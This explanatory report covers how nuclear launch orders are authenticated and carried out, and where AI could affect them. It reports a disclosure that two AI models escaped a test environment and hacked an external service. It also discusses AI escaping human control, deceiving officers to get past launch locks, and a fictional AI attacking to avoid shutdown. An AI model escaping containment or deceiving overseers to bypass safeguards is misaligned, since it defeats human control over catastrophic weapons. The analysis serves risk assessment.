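# How AI systems could affect nuclear launch decisions

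## How a nuclear launch is ordered, authenticated and carried out

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which leaders receive warning of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons has its own version. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because a good deal of this work consists of sifting, summarising and quickly passing on data, much of which software can now do. Even if humans made every formal decision, an AI system with no power to launch could change the outcome if its output shaped what a president believed about an incoming attack.

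The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them between 2025 and 2034. Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War, and replacing it creates an opportunity to introduce AI. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner report in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025) that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, described AI as "central" to the modernisation, with humans still making the final decisions.

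Every nuclear command system must ensure that a valid order always gets through, even during a surprise attack, and that no weapon is ever launched without one. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) calls this the "always/never" dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. States that fear being unable to retaliate accept looser controls, while those that fear an accident or a rogue officer add locks, codes and extra people.

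### From the sensor to the president

American infrared satellites would be the first to detect an attack by land-based missile, because they pick up the heat of a large rocket's exhaust plume almost as soon as it leaves the ground. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), ground stations process the signal and send it to Strategic Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation in Colorado. Radars detect the missile later, because it has to climb into their view. Radars at five sites, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, have a range of about 3,000 miles and would pick up an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. They use its track to estimate where it came from and where it will land.

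The assessment deliberately draws on two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, so that whatever causes a false reading from an infrared camera should not also cause one from a radar. Officials call this "dual phenomenology".

Analysts and commanders interpret the sensor data for the president. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, divides their work into four steps. Surveillance is the detection and reporting of events. Correlation combines the sensor reports with intelligence about other possible hostile activity. In the warning step, operators look at automated displays and confirm what they see by voice with the sensor sites. Assessment is a judgement on whether an attack is in progress. For North America, the commander of NORAD is responsible for that judgement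 and decides how far to trust the sensor data. Computers already do a large part of the first three steps.

The warning teams have no order to refuse at this stage, but they decide how much confidence to attach to a report. Knight-Boyle writes that the president would probably hear of a possible attack if the teams' confidence was high enough, if other intelligence supported it, and especially if the country was already in a crisis with an adversary. False alarms have passed through part of this process before.

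The president joins by telephone or video conference. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers first bring in advisers to work out what is happening, then more senior people, and the president last. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officer at the Pentagon command centre or the head of Strategic Command would bring in the president at once. Meanwhile, aides would be moving the president to a bunker, an aircraft or a motorcade. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the strike options, and the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior military adviser, would add their views if asked. Some of them might be out of reach, and the president may ignore all of them.

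Once the discussion turns to nuclear strikes, the duty officer opens a more formal "decision conference" for selecting, communicating and authenticating an order.

### One person decides

In the United States, only the president has release authority, the legal power to order the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first wrote this down in 1948, and the Pentagon restated it in 2024. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* traces the power partly to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief and partly to statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's note on the authority to launch nuclear forces, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, when chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was part of the "chain of communication" but not the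 chain of command.

The secretary of defense's role is less clear. Lewis and Tertrais cite a senior Pentagon official who testified in 2017 that the order runs through the secretary, but they also cite William Perry, a former secretary, who said that it can bypass the secretary. Nearly every account agrees with Perry that the secretary has no authority to stop the order, though the secretary might help to confirm that it came from the president.

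The president would choose from options that others had prepared. Planning starts with presidential guidance on what nuclear weapons are for, which the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn into more specific instructions. Military planners then select targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. The finished options go into the "Black Book". According to Knight-Boyle, the military simplified the book after President Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could absorb it quickly, and a former aide to President Bill Clinton compared the result to a breakfast menu at Denny's, an American diner chain. In testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote that the department is increasing the options available to the president.

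The president does not have to choose one of the listed options. He or she can wait for the attack to land, or ask Strategic Command to develop a new option immediately, which the military calls adaptive planning. Planners could put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, including a shortened legal review, but would not have time during a crisis to design one with hundreds of weapons for new objectives.

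The Black Book travels in the "football", a leather-covered metal briefcase of about 40 pounds that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. Knight-Boyle and Brookings say the case contains communications equipment, while Lewis and Tertrais say it only stores the options and the secure telephone is separate. On either account, it has no launch button, but lets the president read the options and reach the people who can carry one out.

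### What each code does

Popular accounts have the president carrying "the nuclear codes". At least three different things go by that name, and they do different jobs.

The president uses a card nicknamed the "biscuit" to prove their identity. The National Security Agency produces the card by machine, and the characters on it, sometimes called Gold Codes, reportedly change every day. When the president gives an order, an officer at the Pentagon command centre issues a challenge, and the president answers from the card to show that they are the person entitled to give the order. The card does not launch or unlock anything. Clinton reportedly mislaid his for months, and the main danger was presumably that he could not have promptly proved who he was.

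The command centre then turns the president's choice into an emergency action message, a short coded order to the forces. By public accounts, the message is about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that the centre could send it within a minute of hearing the president's order. Crews check the authentication codes against their own sealed card, and the order is valid only if they match. If the Pentagon centre is out of action, an airborne command post can take over, and a second type of aircraft can relay orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews.

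A permissive action link is a lock in or on the weapon system. Without the right code, nobody can arm or launch the weapon, even if they are convinced they should. Lewis and Tertrais call these codes "enabling", as opposed to the "authenticating" codes that certify an order. Not every force relies on such locks. American missile submarines had no external coded control until about 1997. British submarines still had none when Lewis and Tertrais wrote, and the Ministry of Defence has argued that they don't need one because of the number of people who must act together on board.

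These checks establish where an order came from, not whether the warning behind it was true or the advice sound. If a president believed a false report and ordered a launch, the president would still answer the challenge correctly, the message would authenticate, and the locks would open.

### The crews, and who can refuse

The two-person rule governs much of the chain below the president. Lewis and Tertrais note that the phrase covers several arrangements. Sometimes two people must physically act together, by turning keys or entering parts of a code. Sometimes the law requires a second official to be present and verify the first one's actions. Some countries run separate chains of command for missiles and warheads, so that neither is useful without the other.

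Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of fifty American land-based missiles. A crew that validates the order votes to launch by turning its keys together at the set time, and two votes launch the missiles. The missiles would therefore launch even if six of the ten officers refused, as long as the other four made up two full crews. Launching from a submarine reportedly takes four people, including the captain. Land-based missiles could leave within about two minutes of the order and submarine missiles within about fifteen, and neither kind can be recalled after launch.

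The arrangement makes it very hard for a single officer to start a war and, for the land-based missiles, nearly as hard to prevent one. The president has the authority to order a launch but relies on the crews to physically carry it out, and they have no authority to launch on their own. No two-person rule applies to the president's decision.

American service members must obey lawful orders and can be court-martialled if they do not, but this duty does not cover orders that are "patently illegal". Brookings notes that following orders is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was unlawful. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said publicly that he would respond to an illegal order from President Trump by offering alternatives, as Insinna (2017) reported in *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*. Kehler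 gave Knight-Boyle a similar answer. He would have considered whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake, and whether the strike met the legal standards of necessity, distinction between military and civilian targets, and proportionality. If it failed these tests, he would have stopped to talk to the president.

The Congressional Research Service expects such doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. That seems right for generals, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a missile crew. Lawyers have already reviewed the listed plans, and the message a crew receives, as publicly described, contains a plan, a time and some codes, but nothing the crew could use to judge the circumstances.

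Officers have more room to question a launch order when the president initiates it. Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. In the second kind, no missiles are on their way, so officers would have time to ask why they had received the order and to summon other advisers. The order could still be lawful, because the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, know the system from inside and are confident that a president could not start a nuclear war on a whim. But they are relying on the conduct of particular officers, and two senior officials, neither of whom could veto a launch order, have acted as if that were not enough. Knight-Boyle recounts that in 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told officers to check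 with him or with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order from President Nixon, and that in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term Milley asked officers to call him.

### The minutes available

When the military warns the president of an incoming attack, time is the main constraint. A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Within those 30 minutes, the military has to detect and assess the attack, call and brief the president, and, once the president has chosen a response, authenticate the order, transmit it and carry out the launch. Analysts commonly estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide, and President Ronald Reagan put it at six minutes in his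 memoirs.

Radar provides the most useful check on a satellite warning because it is a second kind of sensor that can confirm or contradict the first, but its data arrives late. If radar first detects the missiles about ten minutes into the flight, a third of the time has already passed. Knight-Boyle notes that a president under this pressure might decide before the radar data came in.

The president has to decide within the half-hour only if he or she wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. Launching in response to a detected attack before it arrives is called launch on warning. American documents also use the term "launch under attack". The policy exists mainly because of the land-based missiles, which sit in silos at fixed positions. A large attack could destroy them, so once one has begun, the president must launch them quickly or risk losing them. Submarines at sea would probably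 survive, which gives the country a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. A president content to retaliate later with these forces can wait to see whether anything explodes.

Analysts disagree about whether the option to launch under attack is dangerous. William Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina argue that American policy pushes the president towards using it, since the alternative is to lose the missiles on the ground. Other critics add that if a president had acted on one of the Cold War's false warnings within the half-hour, it would have started a global nuclear war. Defenders reply that a president who can launch promptly can also decline to, that nobody today would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence. The two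 sides largely agree about the hardware but disagree about what a frightened president would do with a briefing and eight minutes to decide. No public evidence settles that, because no president has ever had to make the decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

Governments describe the role of people in this chain with terms from conventional weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on lethal autonomous weapons takes its definitions from a Pentagon directive. A human is "out of the loop" when a weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A human is "on the loop" when the operator can watch the weapon and halt it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on the same subject. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

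In nuclear command, the distinction depends on what happens if the person does nothing. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until someone approves. A system with a human on the loop acts unless someone stops it, and one with the human out of the loop acts regardless.

American policy since 2022 has been to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Executing" covers the officers who send the message and turn the keys. "Informing" extends back to the satellites, where software already does much of the work and the human's role is harder to define. Under this wording, an officer who glances at a computer's threat assessment and passes it on within seconds has approved it and is in the loop, just like one who first spends five minutes calling the radar sites.

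### Release authority in other states

Most other nuclear-armed states also rely on one leader, though several involve a second official. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making Individual Versus Group Process* concludes that in practically all of them, authority appears to rest with a single head of state. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that wants to end sole authority, puts more emphasis on the differences between states in *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) and presents some of their arrangements as safer models. The details Lewis and Tertrais collected, which describe arrangements in 2019, partly support both views.

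France's system is the closest to that of the United States. The president decides and need not consult anyone. Former insiders have suggested that the head of the president's private military staff then enters a code to authenticate the order, and a security chain, separate from the forces that would fire, verifies that the order is genuine and that the forces carry it out exactly. In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Two officers at the naval headquarters at Northwood authenticate the directive before it goes to the submarine. Former officials told Lewis and Tertrais that the chief of the defence staff does not have to add his codes to the prime minister's, contrary to what some historians have written. The Union of Concerned Scientists maintains that defence officials who thought an order wrongful could lawfully appeal to the monarch, but Lewis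 and Tertrais say only that a prime minister might consult the monarch informally.

Russian doctrine gives the decision to the president. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorisation together. The president and the minister each have a briefcase called the Cheget, and the chief probably has one too. Unlike the American nuclear football, the Cheget is a communication device. The General Staff holds the codes and sends the launch order. Outsiders do not know whether the minister and the chief must agree to a launch or merely confirm the president's decision. A last-resort system named Perimeter exists in case the leadership is dead or out of contact.

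China's forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a body of senior officers under the country's top leader. Xi Jinping was the only civilian among the seven members who took office in 2017, and Lewis and Tertrais infer that the decision to launch would probably be his alone. China has traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles, possibly under a separate command, which would make a hasty launch difficult. A submarine on patrol cannot keep them apart, and in 2019 there was little agreement among outside experts about how Beijing would control one.

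India and Pakistan both have councils that decide on nuclear use. In India, a Political Council of senior ministers is formally the only body that can authorise it, but the armed forces' published doctrine of 2017 reserves the ultimate decision to the prime minister. The national security adviser connects the council with the forces and may act as authenticator. Pakistan's National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, aims for consensus but can decide by majority vote. A former official has said that the enabling code is split among three people. Lewis and Tertrais think that the generals would decide in practice because they hold a majority on the relevant committee. However, they list five civilians and five officers, which is not a majority, so their argument has to depend more on the army's influence in Pakistani politics than on the number of officers on the committee.

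The details of the current American system remain classified, and much of what the public knows about it comes from retired officers, a few declassified papers and unconfirmed press reports. Outsiders can still describe the American launch sequence with some confidence. Less is known about the other nuclear states, and in some places the only source is one anonymous interview or a single translated manual. Outsiders can name the person or body with the authority to order a launch in those states, but they mostly have to guess how the order would be transmitted and who could delay it.

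### Where the result could change

The codes and locks are narrow checks that either pass or fail. The steps before them depend more on judgment, and information or advice could change the result at several of those steps.

AI could first affect a launch decision when sensor data are turned into an assessment. An error there may make a harmless event look like an attack, or a filter may delay the warning of a real attack and leave the president less time to decide. Whether the president is called at all depends on the confidence level attached to the report.

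The conference is another such point, because a president with less than ten minutes works from a summary, and someone or something has chosen its contents, the order of the options and how sure the wording sounds. Adaptive planning adds to this influence, because an option drafted during the crisis gets a shorter review than one that lawyers and planners have worked on for months. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support (software that gathers, summarises or ranks information and options for the person who decides) and targeting as tightly coupled, with the output of each feeding the next. A mistaken detection would then reach the president both as a threat and as a list of targets chosen to meet it. When the president, rather than the military, starts the process, the advice that matters may have come days earlier and from outside the command system.

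Every step depends on communications. A broken link can keep an adviser out of the conference, delay the radar data, or stop a valid order, including one to cease fire, from reaching a crew. Saltini and colleagues point out that most of the American networks also serve conventional forces. A strike or cyber attack meant to hamper a conventional campaign could therefore look to people in a command centre like the start of an attempt to cut the president off from the nuclear forces.

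## Four views of where the danger lies

People who study AI and nuclear weapons mostly agree on how a launch order works, but they disagree about which part of the process AI puts at risk. Some fear that a machine will end up making the launch decision. Others think leaders will never allow this, but that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. US officers, and some people outside the military, expect careful use of AI to improve warning, planning, maintenance and communications. A fourth group worries less about who gives the order than about the information that person receives. These views overlap, and some writers hold more than one.

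### A machine makes the launch decision

A machine could come to control a launch either if a government handed over the decision or if an AI system escaped human control and took it.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe how militaries could hand control to AI systems even if nobody wanted to. In their scenario, officials start by asking AI systems for military plans, and give the systems more influence when the plans turn out better than human ones. Then a new technology makes attacks faster and harder to detect. Military leaders fear that they could not retaliate in time, so they reluctantly automate more of the retaliation. They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their rivals to hold back. Eventually, a system wrongly detects an attack and retaliates. The other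 side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone understands how it started.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they automate and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. Each side might reasonably choose to automate, and together they would create a danger that neither wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues also point to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false, when an automated system might have treated the warning as real.

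Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply similar reasoning to the competition between the United States and China to build AI that matches the best humans at most intellectual work. They expect such a race to speed up military automation and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which could tempt governments to delegate the launch decision to AI. Several governments have promised not to do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They point out that the Soviet Union built Perimeter, its last-resort launch system, and that a weaker state that was falling behind might see automation as a way to keep its position. They grant that AI might decide more rationally than people do, but it might also miss things that humans grasp intuitively, reproduce its makers' biases, or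 be manipulated by an adversary.

Rendall and colleagues also fear that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, argues that such a system would owe its creators no loyalty and pursue its own interests. As evidence that this is likely, he cites OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September and warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". If Coxon is right, the codes that protect launch orders might not stop such a system, though crews would still have to turn the keys to launch American missiles.

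### Leaders keep the decision, but war becomes more likely

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that the fear of AI starting a nuclear war has taken up too much money and attention. He thinks no government will let a machine decide whether to launch, mainly because political leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives.

Singer also gives technical and military reasons. An opponent could try to manipulate the system's data, and there has never been a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons for it to learn from. Militaries want AI for conventional battles, in which they have to find, hit and recheck thousands of moving targets. Nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners usually choose them in advance. Singer compares conventional targeting to finding a needle in a moving haystack, and nuclear targeting to setting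 fire to a haystack in a field. The comparison works for cities and missile silos, but less well for submarines and mobile launchers, which a country would have to find to disarm its enemy.

Singer argues that AI instead raises the risk that humans will choose war, by fuelling an arms race, helping to build weapons that leave less time to respond, and causing miscalculation. He expects miscalculation partly because deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Language models also make errors, and data from past wars may be a poor guide to the next one. Leaders can count an enemy's missiles but cannot measure its AI that way, so they may exaggerate the AI's abilities, as Americans exaggerated Soviet bomber and missile numbers in the 1950s.

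Singer worries most about overconfident humans. Before the First World War, many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first. This belief helped rush them into a war in which the new technologies turned out to favour the defender. Singer hears the same belief about AI today. He would therefore rather regulate hypersonic missiles than pursue bans on AI in nuclear weapons, which he considers symbolic.

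### Careful use improves the system

US officers tend to describe AI as a way of doing existing jobs better and faster. In *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Trevithick (2025) reported on a panel where Major General Ty Neuman, a senior planner at Air Force Global Strike Command, said the next generation of NC3 would have to include AI. Neuman wanted AI to choose the route an order takes from the president to the forces. Messages will have many possible paths, an enemy may have compromised some of them, and he did not think a human operator could tell which was safest. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to plan upgrades, so that fewer systems fail unexpectedly.

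General Cotton of Strategic Command was more interested in planning. He said in 2024 that if a president asked for something new, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured the panel's audience that the president would always make the decision.

Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, makes a stronger argument for decision support. Ford, who oversaw arms control at the State Department in 2020, compares AI advice with what a president has now, a short menu of prepared strikes. Software might let the president spare certain targets, add others, and see roughly how many civilians each version would kill. Ford accepts that the result might be worse than a decision made over several days with many advisers. But a president under attack will have neither, so the software could allow more moral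 judgement than the present system does.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, objects to judging all uses of AI together. He points out that AI is one more way of programming computers, which nuclear forces already use everywhere. Letting AI order a launch would be absurd, while letting a word processor complete a sentence is harmless. For everything in between, he proposes asking six questions:

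- Would a mistake do little harm?
- Are commercial firms doing something similar?
- Do people have time to review the output?
- Can they compare it with known facts?
- Can the rest of the system work without the AI?
- Is there a way to contain the worst failures?

A use is safer the more often the answer is yes. Predictive maintenance does well on this test, but judging an enemy's intentions does badly because nobody can check the AI's assessment against known facts. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control, for example by flagging signs that someone who works with nuclear weapons has become unreliable, or by recognising authorised staff from the way they walk.

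Cotton's proposal to produce new options within minutes is one of the riskier uses of AI by Lin's criteria. A mistake could be catastrophic, and the time saved in drafting an option would help only if someone used that time to check the result.

### A human at the last step is not enough

Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, agrees in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that humans must authorise every launch, but thinks this consensus draws attention away from a harder problem. Much of the information behind a nuclear decision comes from intelligence systems, conventional sensors and networks outside NC3. If those systems use AI, leaders may trust a picture of events without knowing that AI helped to produce it. For example, an analyst could use a chatbot to summarise an ordinary military question, and the summary could end up in a nuclear planning document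 that does not mention the chatbot.

Errors could also spread when one AI system's output becomes another's input. People might miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shanahan expects this bias to be especially dangerous under the stress of a crisis. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

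Shanahan's argument also weakens Singer's claim that leaders are too sure of themselves to defer to a machine. A president can refuse to consult an AI system and still rely on a briefing that AI has shaped.

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. This is hard to reconcile with Neuman's comments six months earlier. A year later, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. She argued that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. She also questioned what human control would mean if events moved so fast that leaders had to rely on AI to keep up.

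Lin illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in which software handles everything from the first satellite reading to a confident recommendation to the president. The president would still make the decision, but would have no other information to base it on.

Slovic and Lin (2026) go further in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, arguing that even accurate information can lead to disaster. They emphasise "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported it, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million.

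The researchers then showed participants both strikes together. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but the share who wanted some nuclear strike rose to 40 percent, and most of them chose the one that would kill 100,000. The comparison seems to have made the smaller strike look moderate. The participants were members of the public, not presidents, and Slovic and Lin describe no role for AI in the experiment. The result does suggest that whoever or whatever draws up a list of options can influence the choice without saying anything false. Ford's software would draw up such lists, though it could also show each option's civilian deaths side by side.

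Biddle (2026) wrote *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* in response to a scare between the United States and China, both nuclear powers, in which AI had played a part. He complains that the technology industry is too preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real threat.

### Where they agree

Almost nobody publicly defends letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Writers who fear that outcome and officers who want more AI in NC3 both reject it, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the decision. Nobel laureates who met in 2026 called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. More than 200 scientists and political leaders have asked for binding global rules on AI. Datamation's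 *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* lists a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons among their proposals, but CoinGeek notes that the campaign gave the ban only as an example and endorsed no specific rule.

There are a few exceptions. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the United States needs its own version of Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz oppose the idea, but they see why a state might be tempted if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike or wanted to make a nuclear threat more believable by leaving a machine to carry it out. Ford sees some logic in autonomous nuclear warfighting in one extreme case, when a full-scale nuclear war has already begun and the only aim left is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before they are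 launched.

The agreement covers only the final decision, and Lin notes that promises to keep humans "in the loop" leave the earlier steps unclear.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute comes down to six questions of fact.

1. Could a launch happen without a human order? Singer and Rendall and colleagues make opposite predictions about what governments will do. Even the main historical example is unclear. Ford describes Perimeter as a machine apparently designed to launch the remaining missiles by itself, while Schwartz and Horowitz say that it would pass the authority to a lower-level official.

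2. Does AI make false warnings of attack more or less likely? Lin thinks that it could help to resolve conflicting signals quickly, but also that it could produce more mistaken ones or make leaders too confident in them. Tests could measure how often a system raises a false alarm, but nobody has data from a real large-scale missile attack to show how often it would miss one.

3. Can people check what AI tells them in the time they have? Neuman wants a human in the loop to guard against corrupted data. But he wants AI to choose message routes because a human cannot tell which ones are safe, and that human would also struggle to spot a bad choice by the AI.

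4. Do AI models lean towards escalation? Singer accepts that language models have readily used nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but he thinks that no leader would give them that role. A leaning could still matter if a model only drafted the options. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) notes that earlier writers had to theorise about how AI would reason in such a crisis, because they had no data on its actual decisions.

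5. How far could a cyber intrusion reach? Coxon's warning implies almost no limit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Support for Space Security and Stability* makes the narrower claim that adversaries, including groups other than states, can already launch attacks that could disrupt nuclear command and early warning. Disrupting a network is very different from sending a valid launch order. AI can also help to defend networks, so its overall effect could go either way.

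6. How much pressure does AI create from outside the command system? Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI could help a country to find and destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons, which would threaten the opponent's second-strike capability. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. But a government that merely feared losing its weapons might still be quicker to launch them, even with humans in charge of every step.

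## Could a launch happen without a human order?

A launch could happen without a human order in two ways. An AI system could seize control of the weapons from the government that owns them, or a government could build a system that launches them automatically. The first depends mainly on how hard the command system is to subvert, and the second on whether leaders are willing to build such a system.

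### Stealing the launch codes

In the film version, a machine gets hold of "the launch codes" and fires the missiles. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions two well-known examples. In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks humanity to avoid being switched off, and in *WarGames*, a supercomputer mistakes a simulated war for a real one. The military has already given the *WarGames* computer access to the arsenal, so it doesn't have to steal anything.

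The American launch sequence, as publicly described, has no single code that a thief could use to launch missiles. The president's card only proves identity. Other codes certify the order and unlock the weapons, but two missile crews must then turn their keys, which a machine that had copied every code could not do.

Several safeguards are physical objects. Missile crews check an order against a sealed card, which they keep in a safe with two locks so that neither officer can open the safe alone. On an American missile submarine, a key needed for launch is in a safe that nobody aboard can open until the launch order supplies the means.

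The weapons also have built-in safeguards. Modern permissive action links, which are coded locks, reportedly shut down after a few wrong entries, and the weapon then has to go back to the factory. One weapons designer described bypassing the lock as very difficult. A separate device lets a missile warhead arm only after it has gone through the acceleration and free fall of a real flight, in that order, so a code alone could not set off a warhead in its silo.

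Old machines with no internet connection are also hard for an online intruder to reach. This protection may shrink as the military replaces old equipment and as AI gets better at breaking into networks. Safeguards also vary between countries. British submarines, which had no coded locks in 2019, rely on the people aboard to prevent an unauthorized launch.

### Were the codes all zeros?

According to a popular story, the American locks were once worthless. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of US nuclear policy, said that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the land-based missiles, set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it feared the codes might not be available in a war. Blair said that until 1977, crews had to confirm that setting as part of the launch checklist.

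The Air Force seemed to deny this. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014 that the service had told the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Read literally, this does not contradict Blair, who described how the command had set the locks and did not claim that anyone had launched a missile with them. The Air Force may have meant to deny the setting too, but its wording is unclear.

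Even if Blair was right, the zeros disabled only one safeguard. Crews still needed an authenticated order and had to turn their keys together. The story matters more as an example of how a military may treat a safeguard that it expects to get in the way. The armed forces resisted the locks for a long time, partly because a malfunction could have put warheads out of action in a crisis. President John F. Kennedy's 1962 order to install them covered only American weapons in Europe. In 1974, Schlesinger found that some shorter-range weapons still had none. Commanders seem to have worried more about the "always" in the always/never dilemma than about the "never". The locks can therefore help stop an AI only if the military uses them properly.

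### Deceiving people instead of machines

The best reply to these points is that an AI far more capable than today's could get past the locks by deceiving the people who open them. Those people are not hard to fool in ordinary life. Singer notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and shared them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found that the Chinese military had asked companies for software to make and detect deepfakes. Rendall and colleagues expect AI that matches the best human experts to make deception possible on a much larger scale, and warn that third parties could use such deception during a crisis between two other states.

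The reply is partly persuasive. Requiring many people to carry out a launch protects against one rogue officer, but much less against a mistake they all share. Missile crews in particular receive almost nothing that would help them judge whether an order makes sense.

If an AI tricked a president into ordering a strike, that would be a different scenario, because the launch would follow a human order. The safeguards that matter in that case are the ones around warning and advice, such as independent sensors and advisers who have time to ask questions, since better locks would not help.

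Public evidence can show that the known launch sequence includes steps that software cannot complete alone, but not how well the classified parts would withstand an attack or how officers would respond to a deceiver more skilled than any they have met. It also doesn't support the claim that a superhuman AI could "hack anything", because the AI would also have to get past a person with a key. Reviewers with full access to the launch system could settle much of this for existing technology by checking whether software alone could complete every step and testing how often staff notice a false order in an exercise. The results would almost certainly stay secret. No test today could give a final answer for an AI that does not yet exist.

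### Orders given in advance

American presidents began delegating part of the launch decision to military officers in the 1950s. Under this practice, known as pre-delegation, a leader authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions.

The 1948 policy reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. A new policy in 1956 allowed the president to authorise their use in advance, and in 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower issued secret instructions that let some commanders use them if they could not reach him. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, thought the most legitimate reason for this was to stop the Soviet Union from paralysing American retaliation by destroying Washington or killing the president. The line of succession offered only limited help because most of the successors might die in the same attack, and Brent Scowcroft, a former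 national security adviser, said in 1981 that few of them knew anything about nuclear command.

The conditions for using this authority arose often. Ellsberg recounts that Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific from Hawaii, lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day. Felt had passed the authority on to subordinates, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii. The arrangement was meant for the aftermath of a nuclear attack, but it gave several officers the power to start a nuclear war during a routine radio failure.

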